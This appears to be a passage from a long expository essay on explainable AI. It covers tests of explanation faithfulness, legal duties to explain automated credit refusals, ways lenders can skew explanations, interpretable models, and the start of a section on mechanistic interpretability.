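Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights, because highlighted punctuation would signal a mistake, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer.

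### Two programs with identical outputs

Suppose the lender has two programs. One calculates 30·I + 10·H + 40·I·N, as before, from income, address and payments. The other stores the scores of all eight possible applicants in a table and looks up the right row. Both give every applicant the same score.

An explanation can be faithful to both programs if it describes only how their outputs depend on their inputs. "We would have approved you with sufficient income and no missed payments" is true of both. The applicant's Shapley values are also the same for both, because they depend only on the outputs. But "the program added 10 points for your address to zero points for your income" is true only of the formula, because the lookup program found her row and returned the 10 stored there without adding anything.

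*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation's agreement with a model's outputs behavioural faithfulness, and its agreement with the model's internal steps explanatory faithfulness. For a neural network, explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match those in each layer.

The applicant can usually ignore this difference, because any change to her application has the same effect in both programs, but it matters to an engineer who has to fix mistakes. If someone mistypes one row of the table, only one of the eight kinds of applicant gets the wrong score. A mistake in the formula's 40 changes the score of everyone with sufficient income and a clean record. The steps also matter when nobody can check every input. A tester can compare the programs on all eight kinds of applicant,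 but a model that reads text has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Knowing how the model works provides some evidence about the untested inputs.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model can predict a natural phenomenon perfectly while working nothing like it, and that measuring behaviour alone cannot distinguish this model from one that shares the phenomenon's structure.

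Many tests of faithfulness have nevertheless relied on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The lender's two programs are a counterexample because they make the same predictions, but one uses arithmetic and the other uses a lookup. Someone who accepted the assumption would wrongly reject an explanation method that correctly described this difference.

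### Removing the inputs that an explanation cites

Most automatic tests delete or alter the inputs that an explanation presents as important, then measure how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two such measures:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the part of it that the explanation cites, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the explanation cites one sentence. If removing that sentence lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. A high value means the sentence mattered. If the model sees only that sentence and still gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A low sufficiency value is better because it means the sentence was nearly enough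 by itself.

These tests rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The assumption can fail when two sentences call the film dull, because deleting either one may leave the probability at 0.90. Comprehensiveness would then be zero for an explanation that cited only one of them, even if the model had used both. The credit formula also violates the assumption, because a clean payment record is worth either 40 points or nothing, depending on income.

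### Randomising the model's parameters

Saliency maps are meant to explain an image classifier by highlighting the pixels a method identifies as important. In 2018, researchers often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how similar the maps remained. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Both tests assume that an explanation of what a model has learned must change when that learning is destroyed or replaced.

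Plain gradients passed the weight-randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model.

This was a useful warning against trusting attractive pictures, but later work showed limits to what the randomisation test can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise scores extremely well, since one noisy map doesn't resemble the next. They also argued that a faithful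 map should keep some of its features when only the upper layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the randomised layers above them can't respond to it either. A method that fails the test is therefore worth investigating, but a pass is weak evidence that its maps are right.

### Editing the input

Another test changes the input and checks whether the explanation reflects the change. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a simple version in which a program inserts a random adjective or adverb into a text. If the model's prediction changes but its new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The assumption is that a word that changed the prediction belongs in the explanation. An explanation that repeated the entire text would always pass, so the test needs some limit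 on length.

Researchers can also edit intermediate steps. If a model fills in a checklist before making a decision, the decision may agree with the checklist even if the model ignored it and used a shortcut. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore checks whether this kind of intermediate structure agrees with the decision, then alters the structure and checks whether the decision changes to match.

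*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP by altering 116 features inside a model that processes text and comparing the effects with SHAP's attributions. The attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the features' importance in one set-up and 0.28 in another, but they did not reliably indicate the direction of the effect in either. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that an attribution need not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the output.

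### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well someone with an explanation can predict what the model will do. Zaman and Srivastava measure it as

accuracy with the input and explanation − accuracy with the input alone

The subtraction removes what the person, or another model in that role, could have guessed without the explanation. The test assumes that an accurate account of a model's reasoning lets the reader predict the model's decisions. Because an explanation can give away the answer, for example by ending "so the review is negative", it is better to ask for predictions on new inputs.

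The result also depends on the reader's ability. Simulatability measures only behavioural faithfulness, because someone who knew the lender's formula could predict every output of the lookup program and still be wrong about how it worked.

### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which three tests each prefer a different explanation of the same output. Two are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The third, infidelity, checks an attribution's numbers directly:

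infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

where φ is the list of attributions, I is a change subtracted from the input x, and s is the model's score. It is the average squared gap between the change that the attributions imply and the change that occurs.

In the example, an input with four features scores 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are calculated from the two features rated highest in each explanation.

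| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature separately, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. Features 3 and 4 seem unimportant when removed separately, yet removing them together lowers the score by 19 points, and all these measurements are correct.

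Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. For example, "Features 1 and 2 matter most" could mean that the score would fall without them, or that they are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency the second, so the purpose of the explanation should determine which test to use. This is persuasive, and it implies that whoever issues an explanation should state what it claims. Otherwise, a lender could choose whichever test its list of reasons passes.

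Some disagreements come from flaws in the tests. Deleting words or covering part of a picture can create an input unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the removed part mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with this by allowing only changes that the model was trained to handle. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it means the tests can't be used on many existing models.

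Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a large language model may still predict the sentiment of a text after someone has removed every word that expresses sentiment. It may also refuse to answer, give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because of a comma. A tester who deletes a phrase once and sees a new answer therefore can't be sure that the phrase was responsible.

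A method can also pass a test because it was designed to have the property being tested. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations check whether attributions add up to the change in output, and methods designed to add up pass automatically. The previous section gave two credit formulas with identical Shapley values, although only one would approve the applicant if her income rose. The Shapley values for both formulas would get a perfect score on this test.

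### Testing the tests

Researchers usually can't settle these disagreements by checking against the correct explanation, because nobody knows exactly how a large network produces its outputs. They can, however, try the tests on models whose workings are already known.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested explanations of decision trees trained on pictures of simple shapes. Each explanation consisted of the pixels that the tree had checked, and a perfect score was 1. On shapes against a black background, two tests based on correlation gave average scores of 0.79 and 0.78, and a test that perturbs regions of the picture gave 0.22. On textured backgrounds, the averages were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23, respectively. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame unnatural inputs, because a blacked-out patch blends into a black background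 but leaves a visible hole in a textured one.

The researchers conclude that the tests are too unreliable for real use. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because their explanations were not perfect in every sense. The explanations identified the right pixels, but the researchers measured each pixel's importance by how well it had separated the training examples. That measure need not match the effect of changing the pixel, so even a good test might give less than 1. The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is stronger evidence against the tests, because the researchers produced the explanations in the same way for both sets of pictures.

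Zaman and Srivastava made pairs of language models that gave the same answer for different reasons, mostly by stating false facts in the prompt. For example, one model's prompt might state that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other's that London is. Both models should answer that Paris is not the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first. A good test should score that explanation higher for the first model than for the second. The table shows how often five of the tests did so, first for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and then for Gemma 2 (9 billion). Guessing would give 0.50.

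| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting words into the input | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Comparing SHAP values for the answer and the explanation | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Replacing the chain of thought with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
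| Rewording the chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Rewording was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of the eight cases. None of the tests was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions. Replacing the chain of thought (the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer) with dots worked well for one model on fact-checking and badly for the other, so a good result on one model doesn't reliably predict the result on another. In a smaller comparison, models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement.

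Yes-or-no tests can score near zero because they often give both explanations the same verdict, and the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava used a yes-or-no version of the test with dots, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.01. These tests seldom distinguish true explanations from false ones, but the low scores don't mean that they rate the false ones higher. There was also some doubt about the right answers for the analogies. A check suggested that the models had often not absorbed the false facts, so those results deserve less weight.

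*Tracr* (2023) offers more certainty by translating readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers then know each step of the computation and can test both explanatory and behavioural faithfulness. But nobody is likely to write a full language model this way, and a method that works on such orderly networks may fail on trained ones.

### How much an explanation can simplify

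An explanation leaves things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation method to misdescribe a complex model on some inputs. They consider it unproductive to keep using counterexamples to declare methods unfaithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly describes explanations as simplified approximations that should stay as close as possible to the underlying computation.

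Faithfulness to behaviour is clearly a matter of degree, but it has no single scale. The two LIME approximations of the lender's formula in the previous section illustrate this:

- −1.6 + 38·I + 10·H + 8·N, which gives more weight to people similar to the applicant
- −10 + 50·I + 10·H + 20·N, which gives everyone equal weight.

The first gives the applicant 8.4 points, close to her real score of 10. But it gives someone with everything in their favour only 54.4 points, wrongly predicting a refusal, and it is also wrong about the only other kind of applicant the lender would approve. The second is 10 points out for every applicant but predicts all eight decisions correctly, so it is more faithful to what would get her the loan, even though the first is more faithful to her score.

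A claim that an explanation is "90% faithful" is therefore almost meaningless without more detail. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* supplies that detail by defining an attribution's faithfulness with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance. The lender could say, for example, that its second approximation is within 10 points for all eight applicants. Even if the formula matched the outputs perfectly, it would not accurately describe the steps in the lookup program, which matter to anyone investigating a fault.

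An explanation is false when it states something untrue about the model, and misleading when it gives the reader a wrong expectation about a case that matters to them. Leaving out a detail doesn't make an explanation false, but it can make it misleading. "Your income was too low" is true of the refused applicant and may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the lender considered her income. But she could wrongly conclude that a higher income alone would get her the loan. A short letter can still be honest if it warns her that income was not the only obstacle.

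## Whether explanation methods satisfy the legal duties

A lender that has to explain a refusal can run SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search and copy the result into a letter. A simple argument suggests that this letter would not satisfy the law:

1. The law requires an account of the procedure that the lender actually applied.
2. A post-hoc method returns an approximation of that procedure, or one of several competing summaries of it.
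3. The applicant can't check whether the account is true.
4. Therefore, the method's output does not discharge the duty by itself.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues defend a version of this argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They point out that an explanation can help someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. Three years later, the Court of Justice of the EU recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR, so the claim about what the law requires is now stronger.

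### How much of the procedure the law requires

The claim fits the GDPR best and American credit law fairly well. It fits Article 86 of the AI Act less well, because that article covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Loans in the EU also come under a third law, the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points to Article 18(8), which gives consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a lender's credit assessment if it involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The processing only has to be "involved", so the right also covers assessments by a loan officer who relied partly on a model. Górski concludes that the directive displaces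 Article 86 for credit scoring, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right.

None of these laws requires a complete account, and an unintelligible account would not satisfy the GDPR. A lender therefore has to select some true statements about its procedure, and the question is whether a post-hoc method can supply them.

### True statements about an unreadable model

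Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black box models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first, and the argument works well against such models. LIME's linear approximation gave the refused applicant from the earlier sections 8.4 points when her real score was 10. But a statement about a model can be true without imitating the model. "We would have approved you with sufficient income and no missed payments" is far simpler than the lender's formula, and the lender can check it exactly by running the model once on the changed application.

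An exact Shapley value is not an approximation either, because only one value is correct once the lender has fixed the model, the applicant and the baseline. Programs can calculate exact values for models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring.

The objection that one decision can have several different but true summaries is harder to answer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a declined applicant with approved applicants. When the comparison is limited to those with more similar records of late payment, the applicant's use of revolving credit contributes most to the unfavourable score. When the applicant is compared with a different group of approved applicants, another factor contributes most. A letter that calls one factor "the main reason" without naming the comparison group therefore claims more than the method established.

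A single decision can also have many counterfactual explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit dataset, which records 20 facts about each applicant.

Even a well-chosen counterfactual probably doesn't meet the GDPR's requirement alone, because it tells the applicant what would have changed the result but not how the lender reached it. The lender could add that its model combines her income, time at her address and payment record into a score, that she scored 10 and needed 60, and that a clean payment record counts only for people with sufficient income. A lender that uses a large neural network can't describe its model so simply, but it can still name the data it used, the threshold and the comparison group.

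### Who can check the letter

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 paper that Rudin co-wrote, says the person who receives the letter has "no way to determine the quality" of an explanation. This is nearly right, but an applicant may notice that the lender has her income wrong. She can also test a counterfactual by making the changes it describes and reapplying, if the lender still uses the same model.

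However, a lender's explanation letter may still be lawful under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* even if the applicant cannot check it, and data protection authorities can check it for her. Górski notes that the AI Act also gives market surveillance authorities access to source code. A lender should therefore keep the model, the application and the settings of its explanation program, so that an authority can repeat the calculation.

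The argument's conclusion holds, but for narrower reasons than its supporters give. A raw list of attributions omits the comparison group and most of the procedure, even when every number in it is correct.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues assessed compliance by scoring explanation methods. A legal expert in the group worked out what explanations each article of the AI Act requires, and the group translated these requirements into properties of the methods.

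In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must concern one decision and come after it. It must cite all the inputs that influenced the output and no others. It must also be short and stay much the same when the input barely changes. They treat resistance to manipulation as a partial requirement. The technical documentation under Article 11 must instead describe the whole model in advance, completely and in detail. Articles 13 and 14 call for both kinds of explanation and set no limit on length.

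They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property. These are the ratings for four of them. Anchors searches for a short if-then rule that nearly always produces the same output, and DiCE searches for counterfactuals.

| Property | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites no irrelevant inputs | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Omits no relevant inputs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Covers the full rationale | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
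| Stable | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Detailed | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The properties form three groups: faithfulness (the first three rows), robustness (the next two) and complexity (the last two). Within each group, the score for an article is

w = Σ λ·s / Σ λ

where s is the rating divided by 5, and λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the average of the groups that the article requires. For SHAP under Article 86, faithfulness is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, robustness is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 = 0.8, and complexity is 0.6 for shortness, so the overall score is 0.80. A method that explains only single decisions is ineligible for Article 11.

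Sovrano and colleagues print the top three methods for each article. The other figures below follow from their formula.

| Method | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Anchors | 0.68 | 0.53 | Ineligible |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules guided by SHAP) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| DiCE | 0.67 | 0.61 | Ineligible |
| Partial dependence plots (average effect of an input) | Ineligible | 0.65 | 0.70 |
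| LIME | 0.40 | 0.30 | Ineligible |

The mapping from articles to properties is useful because it gives engineers and lawyers a common list to discuss. The ranking deserves less weight because it averages the ratings, whereas a lender that breaks one mandatory rule can't make up for it by doing well on another. For example, Anchors ranks second under Article 86 because its brevity raises its average, even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the scheme treats as mandatory.

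The ratings are also uncertain, because ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers revised them, and another team might have revised them differently. When the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and left the ratings unchanged, the order of the methods stayed the same. But if DiCE's stability rating rose from 1 to 2, its score under Article 86 would be 0.71 and it would overtake Anchors.

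Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance and that the ratings are meaningful only relative to one another. Even a perfect score for Article 86 would not mean the duty was fully met, because examining only the model cannot show an applicant how the loan officer used the model's prediction.

SHAP's rating of 4 for resisting manipulation concerns inputs designed to distort an explanation. But an applicant may have more to fear from the lender, which controls the model, the explanation method and the settings.

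### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, where the person explaining and the person asking have opposing interests. A loan refusal is usually adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender. The applicant may also receive only one letter, whereas Bordt and colleagues say that people learn whom to trust over many exchanges, in which someone who gives false explanations eventually loses credibility.

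Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest lender could build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on altered versions of an application, many of which look unlike any real one. A developer can therefore add a component that detects the artificial cases. The system then decides real cases purely by race or sex and artificial ones by a harmless factor, which makes the explanations look harmless.

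A lender can also mislead people without tampering with its model or reporting a wrong number, by choosing whom it compares an applicant with. Suppose a model counts being a woman against applicants. If the lender compares a refused woman only with other women, her sex gets a Shapley value of zero, because she doesn't differ from them in that respect. If it compares her with all applicants, her sex may be the largest factor. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example with two groups in which changing the comparison data moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another.

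The lender's choice of model can also change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on medical records that agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the SHAP explanations for the same prediction could still differ between them. In a separate test on credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

Ordinary data preparation can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important input, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into twelve bands and replaced each age with the median of its band. Age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37, although the model was the same. Both explanations agreed with the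 model's prediction.

This trick is easier to rule out than a selective baseline. After the change, SHAP explained the output for a person of a slightly different age, so a regulator could require lenders to explain the values the model received when it made the decision.

Lenders can also choose which counterfactual explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that he would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. But Bob had also found that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. He should have told her that instead, because he had stated a preference for explanations with fewer changes.

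The explanation Alice received was true, and she confirmed it, but it hid the fact most likely to give her a legal claim. An exact check can therefore establish that a counterfactual is correct, but not that the lender chose it fairly.

### What an examiner can find

An auditor may fail to notice this kind of selection even if the lender discloses its code. Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each person in a census dataset. The company claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten people would have found nothing wrong. For eight of the first 100, a better explanation was available under the company's stated rule.

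When the company instead claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original application, the first ten people were enough to expose it, because that rule produced fewer ties. But a company can look at the possible explanations before deciding which rule to announce.

Random variation also makes manipulation harder to detect. In 25 of 100 comparisons, counterfactuals that were not allowed to change sensitive facts needed fewer changes on average than unrestricted ones, so an auditor can't treat a long explanation as a sign of manipulation. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, detecting explanations that make an unfair model look fair is computationally intractable in the worst case.

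Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the model ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions. She could take a thousand applications, change only the applicant's sex and count how many outcomes change. This would quickly show that the decisions of Bob's model depend on sex, whatever he had told Alice.

The advice is good for examiners, but explanations are still useful to applicants. A test of a thousand cases does not tell Alice why the lender refused her. As BEUC argues, applicants also need information to complain. An authority may never examine Bob's model unless someone complains. Direct tests can also fail if a company prepares for them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls it an open problem to design audits that withstand advanced manipulation.

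Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible and standardised procedures because detection is so difficult. A regulator could set the method, the comparison group and the rule for breaking ties before a lender sees any results. The standard explanation would still be one of several true ones, but the lender would no longer choose it. The standard could also require lenders to disclose whether changing a protected characteristic, such as sex, would by itself have reversed the decision.

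### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes the more thorough solution of using inherently interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. These don't need a second model to explain them, which avoids the risk that the second model might misdescribe the first.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. The simpler model is also less exposed to clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires contain at least one error.

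Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as credit records. People who can read a model can also notice problems in the data and correct them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reprocessing the data after studying the results improved it significantly.

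Later evidence mostly supports a weaker claim, that the loss of accuracy is often small:

- On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues obtained 76% accuracy with a complex tree-based model and 74% with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.
- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) finds that opaque combinations of models are more accurate but that the penalty for an interpretable one is limited.
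- Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.
- *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), on the other hand, cites several studies in which XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was among the best at scoring credit.

Black-box models have also improved since 2018. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828. An interpretable model that only matches XGBoost may therefore score a few points below the best black-box model.

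Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make the newer models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, they replaced the last layer of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified models performed on par with existing ones on 55 datasets. But only the last step is readable, so a lender could show an applicant which past borrowers counted most towards her refusal, but could not explain how the earlier layers determined those weights.

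A hybrid model may be more practical for a bank. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes one that keeps a logistic regression and adds a limited number of terms from decision trees. Such a model could include a rule that a clean payment record counts only with sufficient income, and a loan officer could still read the model.

A lender will probably have to try several kinds of interpretable model. Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for classification, which includes deciding whether to approve a loan. The inaccuracy of one interpretable model is therefore weak evidence that a black box is necessary. It would be reasonable to expect a lender to show that it looked seriously for an interpretable model before using a black box.

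*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) criticizes interpretable models too, arguing that the path through a decision tree can contain any number of irrelevant conditions. The lender in the running example approves people with sufficient income and no missed payments, and refuses everyone else. If its tree tested time at current address first, the applicant's path would begin with her long stay at one address, which had no effect on the refusal.

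The path can also leave out something she needs to know. If the tree tested income first, it would refuse her immediately, and her path would contain only "insufficient income". That is the procedure the lender applied, but it omits the missed payments, which would have ruled her out even with a higher income. An interpretable model makes a true explanation possible, but to make it helpful, the lender would have to show her the whole tree or add a counterfactual.

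Companies also have a commercial reason to resist. Rudin sees no obvious way to profit from a three-rule model that anyone can copy. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) adds that faithful explanations of individual decisions could help a competitor reconstruct the model, and proposes designs that give such explanations without letting someone recover the whole model from a few queries. These designs would protect the company but also prevent applicants from seeing the rest of the model.

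Interpretable models may still leave some opportunities for manipulation. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models in an adversarial setting. A lender could still choose, from many equally accurate models, one that suits its interests, although an authority could at least read the chosen model.

### What people received when they asked

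Court cases give some idea of how organisations explain their decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the customer, CK, received a good score, which could not explain why she was turned down.

In other GDPR cases that Górski discusses, people asked for source code or the formula behind a credit score. Courts generally held that companies didn't have to give people enough information to recalculate their scores. Companies could describe the kinds of data they used, the main factors and the role of automation, and keep their code and exact parameters secret.

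The Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court went further in the companies' favour, requiring them to disclose only the weights that applied across all cases. An applicant who learns that income usually makes up half the score may still not know that her payment history decided her own case. The 2025 judgment requires an explanation of the specific result, so a company that still relied on those rulings would be taking a risk.

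These cases involve people who were dissatisfied enough to sue, so they don't show how often organisations give poor explanations.

### Justifying the decision

Górski argues that technical explanations mainly serve developers and that applicants need a justification, meaning the reasons that support a decision rather than an account of how someone reached it. A judge, for example, has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert also has to do more than report that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise do more than report the score. According to the paper, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require justifications of automated decisions.

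In a justification, the bank would state the refused applicant's income and missed payments and explain why they make repayment unlikely enough to refuse the loan. She could then dispute the reasoning as well as the facts, for instance by arguing that payments she missed several years ago are weak evidence of her current finances. The bank would also have to justify any unusual factor in its model. The Consumer Credit Directive requires assessments to use relevant and accurate financial information, so a bank that counted the age of someone's car would have to show why it was relevant, whereas an attribution would show only that it affected the result.

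A good justification may have nothing to do with the actual reason for the refusal. Bob could write Alice a persuasive letter about her income even if his model had rejected her for being a woman. Judges may also leave their motives out of their judgments, but a higher court can overturn a judgment if its stated reasons are inadequate. By contrast, even if Alice refuted every sentence of Bob's letter, his model would treat the next woman the same way.

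Language models could make this problem worse. Górski suggests that they could write justifications from the details of a case and the output of explanation tools, but concedes that the results might only seem convincing. As a safeguard, Górski proposes that experts write logical rules describing how the scoring system works. These rules would help only if someone had checked them against the model.

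Despite the paper's title, Górski wants the right to an explanation to include both a technical explanation and a legal justification. Including both is more defensible than replacing one with the other. A lender could first identify which facts made the difference by changing them in the application and rerunning the model, and then justify relying on those facts. If the lender found that Alice's sex had made the difference, it could not justify relying on it and would have to reconsider the refusal.

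## Explaining the internal structure of a neural network

The methods in the previous sections mostly explain how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. They can show that a lender would have approved an applicant with a higher income and no missed payments, but not whether its program used a formula or a lookup table. Finding that out means studying the model's internal structure, which can mean three things:

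- The architecture is the layout of the network: how many layers it has, how they connect and what kind of calculation each performs.
- The learned components are the patterns that parts of the network come to detect during training, such as mentions of basketball.
- The algorithm is the series of steps by which those components produce an output. The wave-based method for adding hours, mentioned in the first section, is an example.

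Engineers choose the architecture, so a provider can describe it in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. Training produces the components and the algorithm. The provider may know neither, and researchers have to discover them by experiment.

### A complete record of a microprocessor

Nobody can read a printout of every weight and intermediate value in a neural network. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether standard methods of data analysis could find the structure in a complex system, using a chip that engineers already understood. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers such as the Apple I. Jonas and Kording had a wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the voltage on every wire. They applied standard methods from neuroscience while the chip started up three video games.

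In one experiment, researchers disabled transistors one at a time. Losing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while losing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they belong to simple parts, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". In another experiment, some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.

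An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and then fetches the next one. Each of these functions has its own circuits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The neuroscience methods found real regularities but did not recover this hierarchy.

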